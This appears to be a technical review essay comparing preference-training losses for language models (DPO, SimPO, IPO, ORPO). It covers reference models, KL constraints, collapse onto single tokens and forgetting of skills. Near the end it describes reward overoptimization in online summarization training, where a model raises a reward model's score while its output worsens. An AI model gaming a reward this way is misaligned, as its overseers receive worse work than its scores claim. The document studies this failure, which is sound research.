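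The offset doesn't explain this incoherence either. SimPO's offset was longer than the collapsed per-token model's, 114 against 84, but it spread its bonuses over many tokens. When Li and colleagues added SimPO's offset to base Llama-2, the resulting text was still easy for the original model to predict, with a loss of about 0.6 nats per token. For text from the trained SimPO models, the loss was 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token. Li and colleagues describe the incoherence as a second kind of damage, and its cause remains unknown.

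A low stopping margin doesn't prevent this kind of collapse. The per-token loss with $\beta=10$ produced the same kind of incoherent text, even though its stopping margin of 0.5 nats is close to DPO's 0.3. Unlike DPO, those runs had no reference model and used per-token averaging. Li and colleagues tried a reference model only at $\beta=0.12$, where the problem was collapse onto one token, so a reference model might still have helped at $\beta=10$.

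Reference-free training could make a model's writing incoherent because, unlike DPO, it has to reverse the order of pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly. Base Llama-2 gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability in only 60% of held-out pairs. That share rose to 63% after DPO and to 67–76% after the SimPO runs, so SimPO changed the model's preferences among existing texts far more. Nobody has tested whether this made the SimPO models' writing incoherent.

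SimPO did collapse on both Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 when training used triple the budget and updated all weights, even though its stopping margin of 2.4 nats is far below the typical base gap. The stopping margin limits how far training separates two responses, but the offset barely affects that separation, so a low margin seems to slow the offset's growth without capping it. On Llama-2, the dose passed 1 at around step 3,000.

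Starting from an SFT model changed the outcome. Li and colleagues took the Llama-3 8B checkpoint that Meng and colleagues had fine-tuned and copied their settings ($\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ and a learning rate of $6\times10^{-7}$). At the usual budget the model improved, with a win rate of 63%, not far below the 73% that the dataset's chosen responses achieved against the SFT model. At triple the budget the win rate fell to 34%, and the average negative log-probability of the model's text under the SFT model rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token. No single token came close to dominating the output, and the repetition check flagged none of the samples.

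SFT itself probably gave only modest protection against a takeover. It widened the base gaps of likely dominant tokens by at most 22%. When Li and colleagues transplanted the offset from the collapsed Llama-3.1 run into the SFT model, the median dose was 1.12, compared with 1.27 in Llama-3 8B without SFT. The SFT runs also used a lower learning rate and larger batches, so they took about a quarter as many steps for the same number of examples. More training might have caused the same collapse.

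Nine passes over the same pairs is heavy training. The usual budget is closer to normal practice and has as many examples as three quarters of one pass over the data Meng and colleagues used. At that budget, SimPO made base models' writing worse but improved a model that had been through SFT, which is the kind of model it was designed for. Each SimPO and DPO result in the table comes from a single run. No DPO run started from the SFT model, so DPO might have caused the same drop from 63% to 34%.

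### Better rankings, worse writing

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out responses more accurately tended to write worse responses themselves. Li and colleagues found that the rank correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate against the base model was −0.78 with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as judge and −0.79 with ArmoRM. The full-weight SimPO run with triple the budget had the highest accuracy, 76%, but a win rate of 7%. Win rates instead tended to be higher when more of the probability lost by other tokens had gone to the ten tokens that the base model rated most likely, with a correlation of 0.74 for one judge and 0.87 for the other.

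The 17 runs used several different losses, so part of the correlation reflects the difference between DPO, which hardly changes the ranking by average log-probability, and losses that train on that quantity directly. The correlation doesn't show that ranking accuracy and quality move in opposite directions throughout a single run. Between the two SimPO runs from the SFT model, though, accuracy rose from 67% at the usual budget to 75% at triple that budget, while the win rate fell by almost half.

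Reward models also score degenerate text unreliably. Skywork-Reward-V2 gave the collapsed per-token model a win rate of 25%, well above SimPO's 7%, although 99% of the collapsed model's samples were degenerate. ArmoRM gave the same model 6%. The two reward models' scores agree on which runs are healthy, but their ranking of the bad runs is not very informative.

Repetition counts can miss some kinds of collapse, including SimPO's strings of unrelated words, a model that cycles through forms of one word, and a model whose dominant token appears only after the visible answer has ended. The size of the preference margin does not give a safe stopping point either, because one token began to dominate at a margin of 13 to 27 nats on OLMo-3 7B but only at 44 to 59 nats on OLMo-2 7B.

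The offset itself was an earlier warning sign. Anyone with the models from before and after training can calculate it and list the tokens it favours most. In seven of nine models that Li and colleagues tracked every 50 steps, the token that later took over had already entered the top eight, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. They found this by analysing finished runs and have not yet used it to stop a run before it collapses.

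### Penalizing the offset

If the offset causes the collapse, a loss that penalizes it should prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues kept the subtraction that hides the offset from the rejected responses' scores and added one or both of two penalties. One grows with the offset's length. The other, the loudness penalty, grows with the largest bonus the offset gives to any token:

$$\lambda\,\kappa\log\sum_v e^{(w_v\cdot b)/\kappa}$$

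Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\kappa$ is a constant. The smaller $\kappa$ is, the more the largest bonus dominates the sum.

On the driving data, they combined this with a supervised term on the chosen response. They tested four models (Llama-2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1), three of them at triple the usual budget. None collapsed, and ranking accuracy stayed between 94% and 96%. For Llama-2 at triple the budget, they also tried three remedies that act on the likelihoods of the responses instead of on the offset. One was the supervised term alone. The other two, N-DPO and DPO-Positive, compare likelihoods with a reference model. N-DPO uses length-normalized scores, and DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

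| Remedy | Share of lost probability taken by the leading token (%) | Degenerate samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term alone | 71 | 2 |
| N-DPO | 78 | 18 |
| DPO-Positive | 81 | 24 |
| Supervised term, hidden offset and loudness penalty | 20 | 6–12 |

With the supervised term alone, the samples looked better than with the penalty, but one rare token still dominated the underlying probabilities. The supervised term protects the chosen answer but doesn't affect what comes after it, and Li and colleagues found that the dominant token can move there. A user would see that token only if the model kept writing past the end of its answer. With the penalty, the leading token was an ordinary one, such as a full stop.

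The penalties did not always prevent collapse when the two OLMo models were trained for six times the usual budget. With the loudness penalty alone, the models collapsed onto a related token instead. With the length penalty added, about half the lost probability went to punctuation and the end-of-text token. Adding a third penalty, on position-specific changes, solved the problem for OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 began to cycle through forms of one word.

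On UltraFeedback, text quality depended more on the supervised term than on the penalties. The full recipe had a win rate of 65% against base Llama-2, about the same as the supervised term alone (64%) and DPO (66% to 68%). Cutting the supervised term's weight from 1 to 0.1 lowered the recipe's win rate to 52%. With the offset hidden and loudness penalized but no supervised term, the win rate was 17%.

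## Does keeping a reference model prevent these losses?

Keeping a reference model only partly prevents these losses. Some models trained with DPO, which uses a reference model, have lost mathematical skill, and a few have stopped writing coherent text. When researchers removed the reference model from a loss function and changed little else, the drop in performance ranged from nothing to several points on a chat test. Much of the difference depended on whether the loss function summed or averaged log-probabilities.

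### One number for each pair

Everything the reference model contributes to DPO training comes down to a single number for each pair. Meng and colleagues show this by regrouping the DPO margin. Write $\Delta$ for the trained model's own log-ratio, $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)$. The margin is then

$$\beta\Delta-\gamma_{\text{ref}},\qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

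The reference model is frozen, so each pair's $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ stays the same throughout training. It has the same position in the loss as SimPO's target margin $\gamma$, which is one constant for all pairs.

The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\left(\gamma_{\text{ref}}-\beta\Delta\right)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

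The bracket sets the direction of the update, and the reference model appears only in the weight in front of it. On any one pair, DPO and the same loss without a reference model therefore push the model in the same direction, but differ in how hard and how long they push. This table shows the difference for three pairs with $\beta=0.1$. The starting lead is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one before training. The last two columns give the change in that lead needed to reach a margin of 5, where a pair has almost no influence left.

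| Starting lead (nats) | First weight, no reference | First weight, DPO | Change needed, no reference (nats) | Change needed, DPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 80 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| +30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 20 | 50 |

With a reference model, every pair starts with the same weight and needs the same change, whereas training without one concentrates on the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly and has to move them furthest. The reference model therefore restrains training, but the restraint applies only to the gap in log-probability between the two responses in a pair.

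### What the KL guarantee covers

DPO's connection to a KL penalty holds for $\pi^*$, the best possible model under the RLHF objective. That model must score at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Rearranging gives a bound on drift:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

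If the best model $\pi^*$ scores 2 more units of reward than the reference model and $\beta$ is 0.1, it can have drifted from the reference by at most 20 nats. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use this bound to argue that a DPO stage can change how a model retrieves its knowledge while leaving the stored knowledge mostly intact. The bound helps only if the gain in reward is finite and training reaches $\pi^*$, and both conditions are doubtful in practice.

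On the second condition, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum if every possible response has some chance of being compared and some probability under the reference model. Real datasets fall far short of this. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about $10^{450}$ different responses of 100 tokens, and a preference dataset usually has two responses per prompt. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Very different models can therefore minimize it equally well, as in the earlier example of the two summaries.

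RLHF avoids this gap because it computes the penalty on text the model has just generated. If the model starts to produce strange responses, some of them appear in the sample and raise the penalty. DPO never samples from the model, so such responses affect its loss only if the dataset contains them.

The doubt about finite rewards comes from Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, the squared loss with a fixed target. They start from a more general objective, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, sets out as

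$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}\left[\Psi\left(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\right)\right]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that people prefer the model's response $y$ to a comparison response $y'$, $\Psi$ is a function that turns this probability into a reward, and $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$. DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q)=\log\left(q/(1-q)\right)$. A response that 80% of people prefer then gets a reward of 1.4, one that 99% prefer gets 4.6, and one that everybody prefers gets an infinite reward. No finite penalty can offset an infinite reward, so the optimal model gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$.

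People may rarely be unanimous in their preferences, but datasets often record only one verdict per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous. Jiang and colleagues summarize the conclusion as DPO overfitting the preference data and ignoring the KL term. According to the survey, DPO overfit in a synthetic experiment with a bandit, a toy problem with a small set of options, while IPO did not. Real training runs end long before any probability reaches zero, so $\beta$ still matters a good deal in them.

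IPO uses the preference probability itself as the reward, $\Psi(q)=q$. This can't exceed 1, so the bound on the ideal model's drift becomes $1/\tau$, or 10 nats at $\tau=0.1$. The loss that follows from it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is again the trained model's log-ratio and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. At $\tau=0.1$ the chosen response should gain exactly 5 nats on the rejected one, and the loss goes up again if it gains more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this finite target as regularization that DPO lacks. But IPO, too, looks only at the difference between two responses, so Jiang and colleagues' objection applies to it just as well. The results of Meng and colleagues give little reason to think that a finite target is enough. In their Llama-3-Base setup, IPO lost 24 points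 on GSM8K, more than either DPO or SimPO.

A third argument concerns the KL divergence itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, cites a result by Huang and colleagues, who replaced the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence and obtained an algorithm that is provably robust to overoptimization, as standard DPO is not. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio where the KL divergence averages its logarithm:

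$$\chi^2\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

Suppose a model moves a tenth of its probability to a response that the reference model gave a one-in-a-million chance. That response adds about 1.2 nats to the KL divergence but 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds in the optimal model by about 22,000. If the penalty is half the chi-squared divergence with the same $\beta$, the same unit of reward adds 10 to the ratio of the response's trained probability to its reference probability, so one badly overrated response can do much less damage.

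All three arguments count against relying on DPO's implicit constraint, but none supports training without a reference model. IPO and the chi-squared method both keep the reference model, and the chi-squared method constrains the trained model to it more tightly.

### Loosening the constraint

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much the strength of the constraint matters. They trained two fine-tuned models, Tulu 2 7B (based on Llama-2) and a version of Mistral 7B, with DPO for three passes over UltraFeedback, using each starting model as its own reference. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The last column of this table shows how often the Mistral model assigned a higher total log-probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one in held-out pairs.

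| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Tulu 2 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Mistral 7B, pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4 |

Both models did best with a constraint five to ten times looser than the usual $\beta=0.1$, and both got worse when it was loosened slightly further. Tulu 2 stopped producing usable text at $\beta=0.005$, even though its loss still included the reference model. A smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, degenerated at $\beta=0.001$. As in the SimPO runs with a large target margin, ranking accuracy kept improving while the answers deteriorated.

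These values of $\beta$ are easier to compare with SimPO's if we convert them to a stopping margin, the gap per token at which a pair has almost no influence left on training. For UltraFeedback responses of 182 tokens, the average in Li and colleagues' experiments, DPO's stopping margin is 0.3 nats per token at $\beta=0.1$, 2.7 at 0.01 and 5.5 at 0.005. SimPO's is 2.4 at $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1$. So when Liu and colleagues tuned DPO for the best Mistral chat score, its stopping margin was about the same as SimPO's, although DPO measures the gap relative to the reference model and SimPO measures it directly. The usual description of DPO as cautious and SimPO as aggressive therefore depends heavily on leaving DPO's $\beta$ at its default.

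Liu and colleagues also measured how each token's probability changed, by averaging the difference between its log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. A change of −10 nats makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, while a small group changed much more, especially at small $\beta$. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-response token had the largest drop, and models trained with a smaller $\beta$ generally wrote longer answers.

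DPO doesn't prevent a large shift on a single token, because its loss depends only on the log-ratio summed over the whole response. In a response of 200 tokens, a shift of 10 nats on one token adds as much to that sum as a shift of 0.05 nats on every token. The small shifts would be hard to notice, but the large one could stop a model from ever finishing its answer.

### Removing only the reference term

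Liu and colleagues then removed the reference probabilities from the DPO loss and kept the rest of its form, including the use of total log-probabilities. Comparisons between DPO and SimPO can't isolate this change. The resulting loss is CPO's preference term without its supervised term. On a pair, it equals $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the trained model's log-ratio.

They also tried a reference distribution that ignores the prompt. For this they used the fixed SFT model's probability of the response on its own, so a response earned a high reward if the prompt made it more likely than it would otherwise be. All runs started from the same Mistral model, each with its best $\beta$:

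| What the reward subtracts | Best $\beta$ | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Pairs in the right order (%) | Mean length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 7.57 | 43.5 | 205 |
| Reference model, with the prompt (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 359 |
| Reference model, without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2 | 389 |
| Nothing | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7 | 745 |

Removing the reference term lowered the score by 3.4 points, about two fifths of DPO's gain, and doubled the length of the answers. The model still improved on its starting point and did not collapse, although Liu and colleagues found its long answers overly verbose.

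The best $\beta$ without a reference model, 100, is ten thousand times DPO's. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a large $\beta$ prevents degeneration by favouring varied output, since a uniform reference turns the KL penalty into a bonus for entropy. A large $\beta$ also limits how far training can push a pair, as the reference model does in DPO. At $\beta=100$, a pair has almost no influence once the chosen response's total log-probability is 0.05 nats higher than the rejected one's. Pairs that the starting model already ranks correctly therefore drop out of training at once, and the others drop out as soon as their order switches.

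Keeping a reference model doesn't fix the problem of length, though it seems to reduce it. Training on an answer's total log-probability favours long answers, as happened when Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO. Even the prompt-free reference seems to counteract this. It contains no information about how the starting model would have answered the prompt, yet it kept answers close to DPO's length. Much of what the reference model does for DPO may be to counteract the effect of length, which SimPO does by dividing by length.

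Meng and colleagues provide the other half of the comparison. When readers asked whether SimPO's two additions would also help DPO, they trained DPO with division by length and, separately, DPO with a constant target margin. Put next to their earlier results, the first variant completes a set of four losses. These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Log-probabilities | Reference model | Mistral-Base (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) |
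|---|---|---|---|
| Total (DPO) | yes | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| Total (SimPO without division by length) | no | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| Average (length-normalized DPO) | yes | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Average (SimPO) | no | 21.5 | 32.1 |

With totals, the loss without a reference model did worse in both setups. The 3.2-point gap on Mistral-Base is close to the 3.4 points that Liu and colleagues measured on a similar model. With averages, dropping the reference model did not lower the score on Mistral-Base, and the score on Mistral-Instruct was much higher without it.

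The loss functions without a reference model in this table also have a tuned constant margin, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the reference model's effect. SimPO with its margin set to zero scored 16.8% on Mistral-Base. The reference model's separate number for each pair adds about 4 points to that, and a well-chosen constant adds slightly more. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO scored 30.9% even without a margin, so there the reference model's numbers seem to have lowered the score. Adding a constant to ordinary DPO didn't improve the score on Mistral-Base (15.2%) and lowered it to 23.0% on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues think this is because DPO already has a margin for every pair.

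Meng and colleagues explain that dividing by length helped DPO on Mistral-Base because the chosen responses in that dataset tend to be longer, whereas the two lengths are similar in the Mistral-Instruct data. That explains why Mistral-Instruct didn't gain, but not why it fell by 5 points. Poor settings might explain the fall. Ahrabian and colleagues, who searched a wider range of settings on another model, found that the best runs of SimPO and length-normalized DPO scored nearly the same. Meng and colleagues never combined the two additions in one loss, and they give only chat scores for these variants, so their experiment can't show whether length-normalized DPO would have preserved more of the models' mathematical ability.

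### Other choices of reference model

The reference model doesn't have to be the starting model. Liu and colleagues replaced it with two stronger chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, and searched for the best $\beta$ again:

| Reference model | Score after training Mistral 7B (%) | Score after training Tulu 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
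| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The best combination improved Mistral's score by 4 points. It used $\beta=1$, a hundred times the best value when Mistral was its own reference. Liu and colleagues suspect that the trained model and its reference have to be related, since Mistral did best with another Mistral as its reference and Tulu 2 did best with another Llama.

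An unsuitable reference model did more harm than a weak constraint toward a suitable one. Tulu 2 degenerated at $\beta=0.1$ with Mistral as its reference, though it had trained normally at that setting with itself as the reference. Its best run with Mistral, at $\beta=1$, left it with a lower score than before DPO.

These results suggest that the reference model is more than an anchor. When it differs from the starting model, staying close to it no longer means staying close to the starting point, and the margins do not begin at zero. The reference model sets a target for each pair. A stronger, related model may set better targets, which the trained model follows closely when $\beta$ is large. An unrelated model can set targets that the trained model reaches only by distorting its own text.

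### Comparisons with equal tuning

Many published rankings of these methods are unreliable because the researchers tuned some methods more carefully than others. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to correct for this, using about 651 GPU-days of compute. They started every method from the same SFT model and generally tried at least six values of $\beta$ with several learning rates. They also removed ORPO's supervised term and added a $\beta$, so their version has neither a reference model nor a supervised term to constrain it.

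The table shows their results for summarization and mathematics. A Llama 3.2 3B model wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o compared them with reference summaries. For mathematics, two Qwen 2.5 models were trained on pairs of worked solutions, and the figures are averages over six tests, including GSM8K and two sets of AIME competition problems.

| Method | Reference model | Summaries, win rate (%) | Mathematics, 7B (%) | Mathematics, 14B (%) |
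|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | yes | 91.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | yes | 91.4 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | no | 91.6 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, preference term only | no | 90.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 |

SimPO scored slightly over a point below DPO in mathematics at both model sizes, a gap larger than the variation between random seeds. ORPO matched DPO at 14 billion parameters and nearly did at 7 billion. In a separate chat experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scored 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 23.4%, while DPO led on Arena-Hard by 17.5% to 15.3%. If a reference model were important to final quality after careful tuning, ORPO should have fallen behind more clearly. These tests all measure skills that the training data covered, so they provide little evidence about forgetting.

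The best DPO run on Llama 3.1 8B used $\beta=0.003$, which gives a stopping margin of about 9 nats per token for responses of 182 tokens. SimPO's best settings, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, give a margin of 5.5. ORPO's best $\beta$ for mathematics at 7 billion parameters was 0.001, so small that the weight on each pair hardly moved from half its maximum throughout the run. That run also had no reference model and no supervised term, yet the resulting model solved 83% of GSM8K, the same as DPO.

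Something else must have held it back, most likely the length and pace of training. The run made one pass over 52,864 pairs, or about 413 steps, at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$. (A tiny $\beta$ also shrinks the gradient, but the Adam optimizer rescales its updates and should undo most of that.) The length and pace of training may also explain why Liu and colleagues' Tulu 2 model broke down at $\beta=0.005$ after up to three passes, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO model with an even smaller $\beta$ after one pass.

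Gorbatovski and colleagues found one situation where a reference model appeared to help. They repeated their chat training from SFT models trained on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations. When the SFT model was trained on only 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO. From about 10% onwards, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score. The result at 1% to 5% agrees with Li and colleagues' experiments, where DPO improved a base model that SimPO made incoherent.

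Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested three methods that compare each response with the reference model separately, which in principle constrains the response's absolute probability. Even in these methods, a reference model wasn't sufficient. With 3% of the SFT data, all three did worse than ASFT, a relative of ORPO that has no reference model.

### Forgetting with the reference model in place

Meng and colleagues' GSM8K results showed that DPO can damage skills its training data doesn't cover. Jiang and colleagues found the same with different data. They fine-tuned one Mistral 7B model for the HellaSwag test and another for mathematics, using the worked problems in MetaMathQA. They then trained the models with DPO or IPO on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and safety.

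| Test | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) | After IPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| MATH | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

Both methods keep a reference model, but the model still lost what it had just learned with each of them, and its MATH score fell by about a quarter. Its score on TruthfulQA, which is closer to the subject of HH-RLHF, improved at the same time.

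However, DPO didn't always lower the HellaSwag score. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on the chosen HH-RLHF responses, and DPO then raised its score from 77.3% to 82.0%. In both experiments, the score after DPO was between 80% and 82%. So the loss in the first experiment looks more like the model losing the benefit of special preparation for the test than damage to its general ability to choose a plausible continuation. The same may be true of the mathematics, but Jiang and colleagues don't report GSM8K or MATH scores for a model without that preparation.

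Their own method trains without a reference model. In the experiment where HellaSwag rose, the method averaged 62.0% over the benchmarks, the same as DPO. In the other experiments, they combined it with further training on the SFT data. GSM8K rose to 67.1% and MATH fell by only a point, so the added training protected math skills better than the reference model had.

Yamamoto and Kawahara report much less forgetting. They first taught Llama 3 8B Instruct the contents of 265 articles and stories by continuing its pretraining on 449 million tokens of synthetic text. They then trained it on preference pairs, with the correct answer to a question as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The average score across six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, fell by 7.1 points over the whole process, but only 0.8 points of the drop came from the preference stage.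 The other preference losses they tried, including DPO, had similarly small effects.

Half of the data in that stage was general preference pairs, added to prevent forgetting. The paper acknowledges that these pairs contributed but doesn't measure how much, so the result can't be attributed to the reference model alone.

The model was less stable on the subject it was being taught. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style, so DPO was suppressing knowledge the model had just acquired. Style-debiased DPO reverses the preference in such pairs and weights them so that the effects of style cancel out. This table gives both methods' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the articles, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. Before preference training, accuracy was 56.2%.

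| Learning rate | DPO, best (%) | DPO, end (%) | Style-debiased, best (%) | Style-debiased, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 52.8 | 47.0 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.0 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.5 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 57.2 |

At the highest learning rate, both methods lost about 6 points between their best checkpoint and the end of training. Halving the learning rate reduced this drop to less than 1.5 points. Every run used the same reference model, which didn't stop the decline or fully prevent repetition. In the style-debiased runs, the share of answers that repeated themselves up to the length limit grew from 2.8% at the best checkpoint to 14% at the end.

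A second experiment shows how much the labels alone can affect accuracy. Yamamoto and Kawahara taught a Llama 3.1 8B model facts that had changed over time and asked it which fact was true in a given period. Accuracy was 88.5% before preference training. It fell to 73.8% with ordinary DPO but rose to 98.2% with the style-debiased version. Both versions used a reference model. Ordinary DPO reduced accuracy because the training data marked correct answers as bad, and staying close to a reference model couldn't compensate for that.

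### How much of the damage comes from the missing reference model

The experiments that come closest to isolating a single change suggest several causes, and removing the reference model is rarely the largest. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score of Liu and colleagues' Mistral model by 3.9 points, slightly more than removing the reference term did. Doubling SimPO's learning rate on Llama 3 lowered GSM8K by about 20 points, while SimPO and DPO differed by at most about 7 points in the original setups. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's second experiment, correcting for misleading pairs added 24 points with the reference model still in place.

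Averaged over the four original setups of Meng and colleagues, DPO lost three quarters as much as SimPO on GSM8K, a test of mathematics. As a rough estimate, then, the absence of a reference model would explain only a quarter of SimPO's loss, even if it were responsible for the entire difference. When they repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with better-ranked pairs, DPO lost 14.2 points and SimPO 13.0. Taking this result into account lowers that share to about a sixth. The results varied widely across setups, and on Llama-3-Base SimPO lost nearly twice as much as DPO. The two loss functions also differ in $\beta$, averaging and margin, any of which could have widened or narrowed the gap.

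Whether chat quality depends on keeping the reference model depends on how the loss treats length. A loss that uses total log-probabilities needs the reference model or some other correction for length, but one that uses average log-probabilities seems to do equally well with a sensible constant in the reference model's place.

Collapse is the hardest case to settle. Adding a reference model made no difference to Li and colleagues' per-token loss, and Liu and colleagues' DPO runs failed despite having one when $\beta$ was small enough. But DPO has coped better than SimPO with models that had little or no SFT, and the reference model is a plausible reason. Training SimPO and length-normalized DPO from the same weak starting point, with the same $\beta$ and learning rates, would separate the effect of the reference model from that of the other differences. Testing those models on GSM8K would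 show whether the reference model also helps preserve mathematical ability.

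## What changes when the model trains on its own samples?

Dropping the reference model is riskier when a model trains on its own new responses and a second model scores them. In summarization experiments, training this way without a reference model often made the summaries worse, at settings where training with a KL penalty was stable. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, many developers now drop the KL penalty, apparently with little harm.

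### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

DPO and SimPO usually train offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs. Meng and colleagues tested SimPO only offline. In online training, the model generates new responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch.

One clear advantage of online training is that a good reward model can give low scores to strange text as soon as the model starts to write it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to find the best model only if the data covers the responses that any model might write, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the responses the best model would write.

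The weak point of online training is the reward model, which was trained on older responses. If it overrates some kind of bad response, training will make that kind more common in the next batch. An offline pair loses its influence once the gap between its two responses is wide enough, but a reward model can keep giving higher scores as the responses change further.

### SimPO as a reward plus an entropy bonus

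Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, asked whether SimPO's success offline would carry over to online training. They first needed an online objective that corresponds to SimPO. Take the RLHF objective and replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right),\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

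The derivation then follows DPO's, with no reference model in it. The best model and the reward it implies are

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)},\qquad r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x)$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, $Z(x)$ cancels again, and the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)$$

This is CPO's preference term, which is SimPO without the target margin or the division by length. Çağatan and Akgün state that neither of these follows from the derivation. They treat the division by length as a practical addition that stops the model from exploiting length, and the target margin as one that replaces the margin DPO gets from its reference model.

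### The experiment

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The training method, RLOO, samples several summaries of a post and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. The two kinds of run differed in what they added to the reward model's score $r_\phi$:

$$r_\phi+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_\phi+\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

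The left-hand version is the usual KL penalty, with $\beta=0.05$. The right-hand version is the entropy bonus, tested at six strengths from 0.01 to 0.5 and divided by length so that longer outputs don't get a larger bonus just for being longer. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. The study covered more than 40 configurations.

A run counts as overoptimized when the reward model's score keeps rising while the summaries get worse. These were the outcomes:

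| Model | Learning rate | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | $10^{-6}$ | stable | overoptimized |
| 1B | $10^{-7}$ | not tested | stable |
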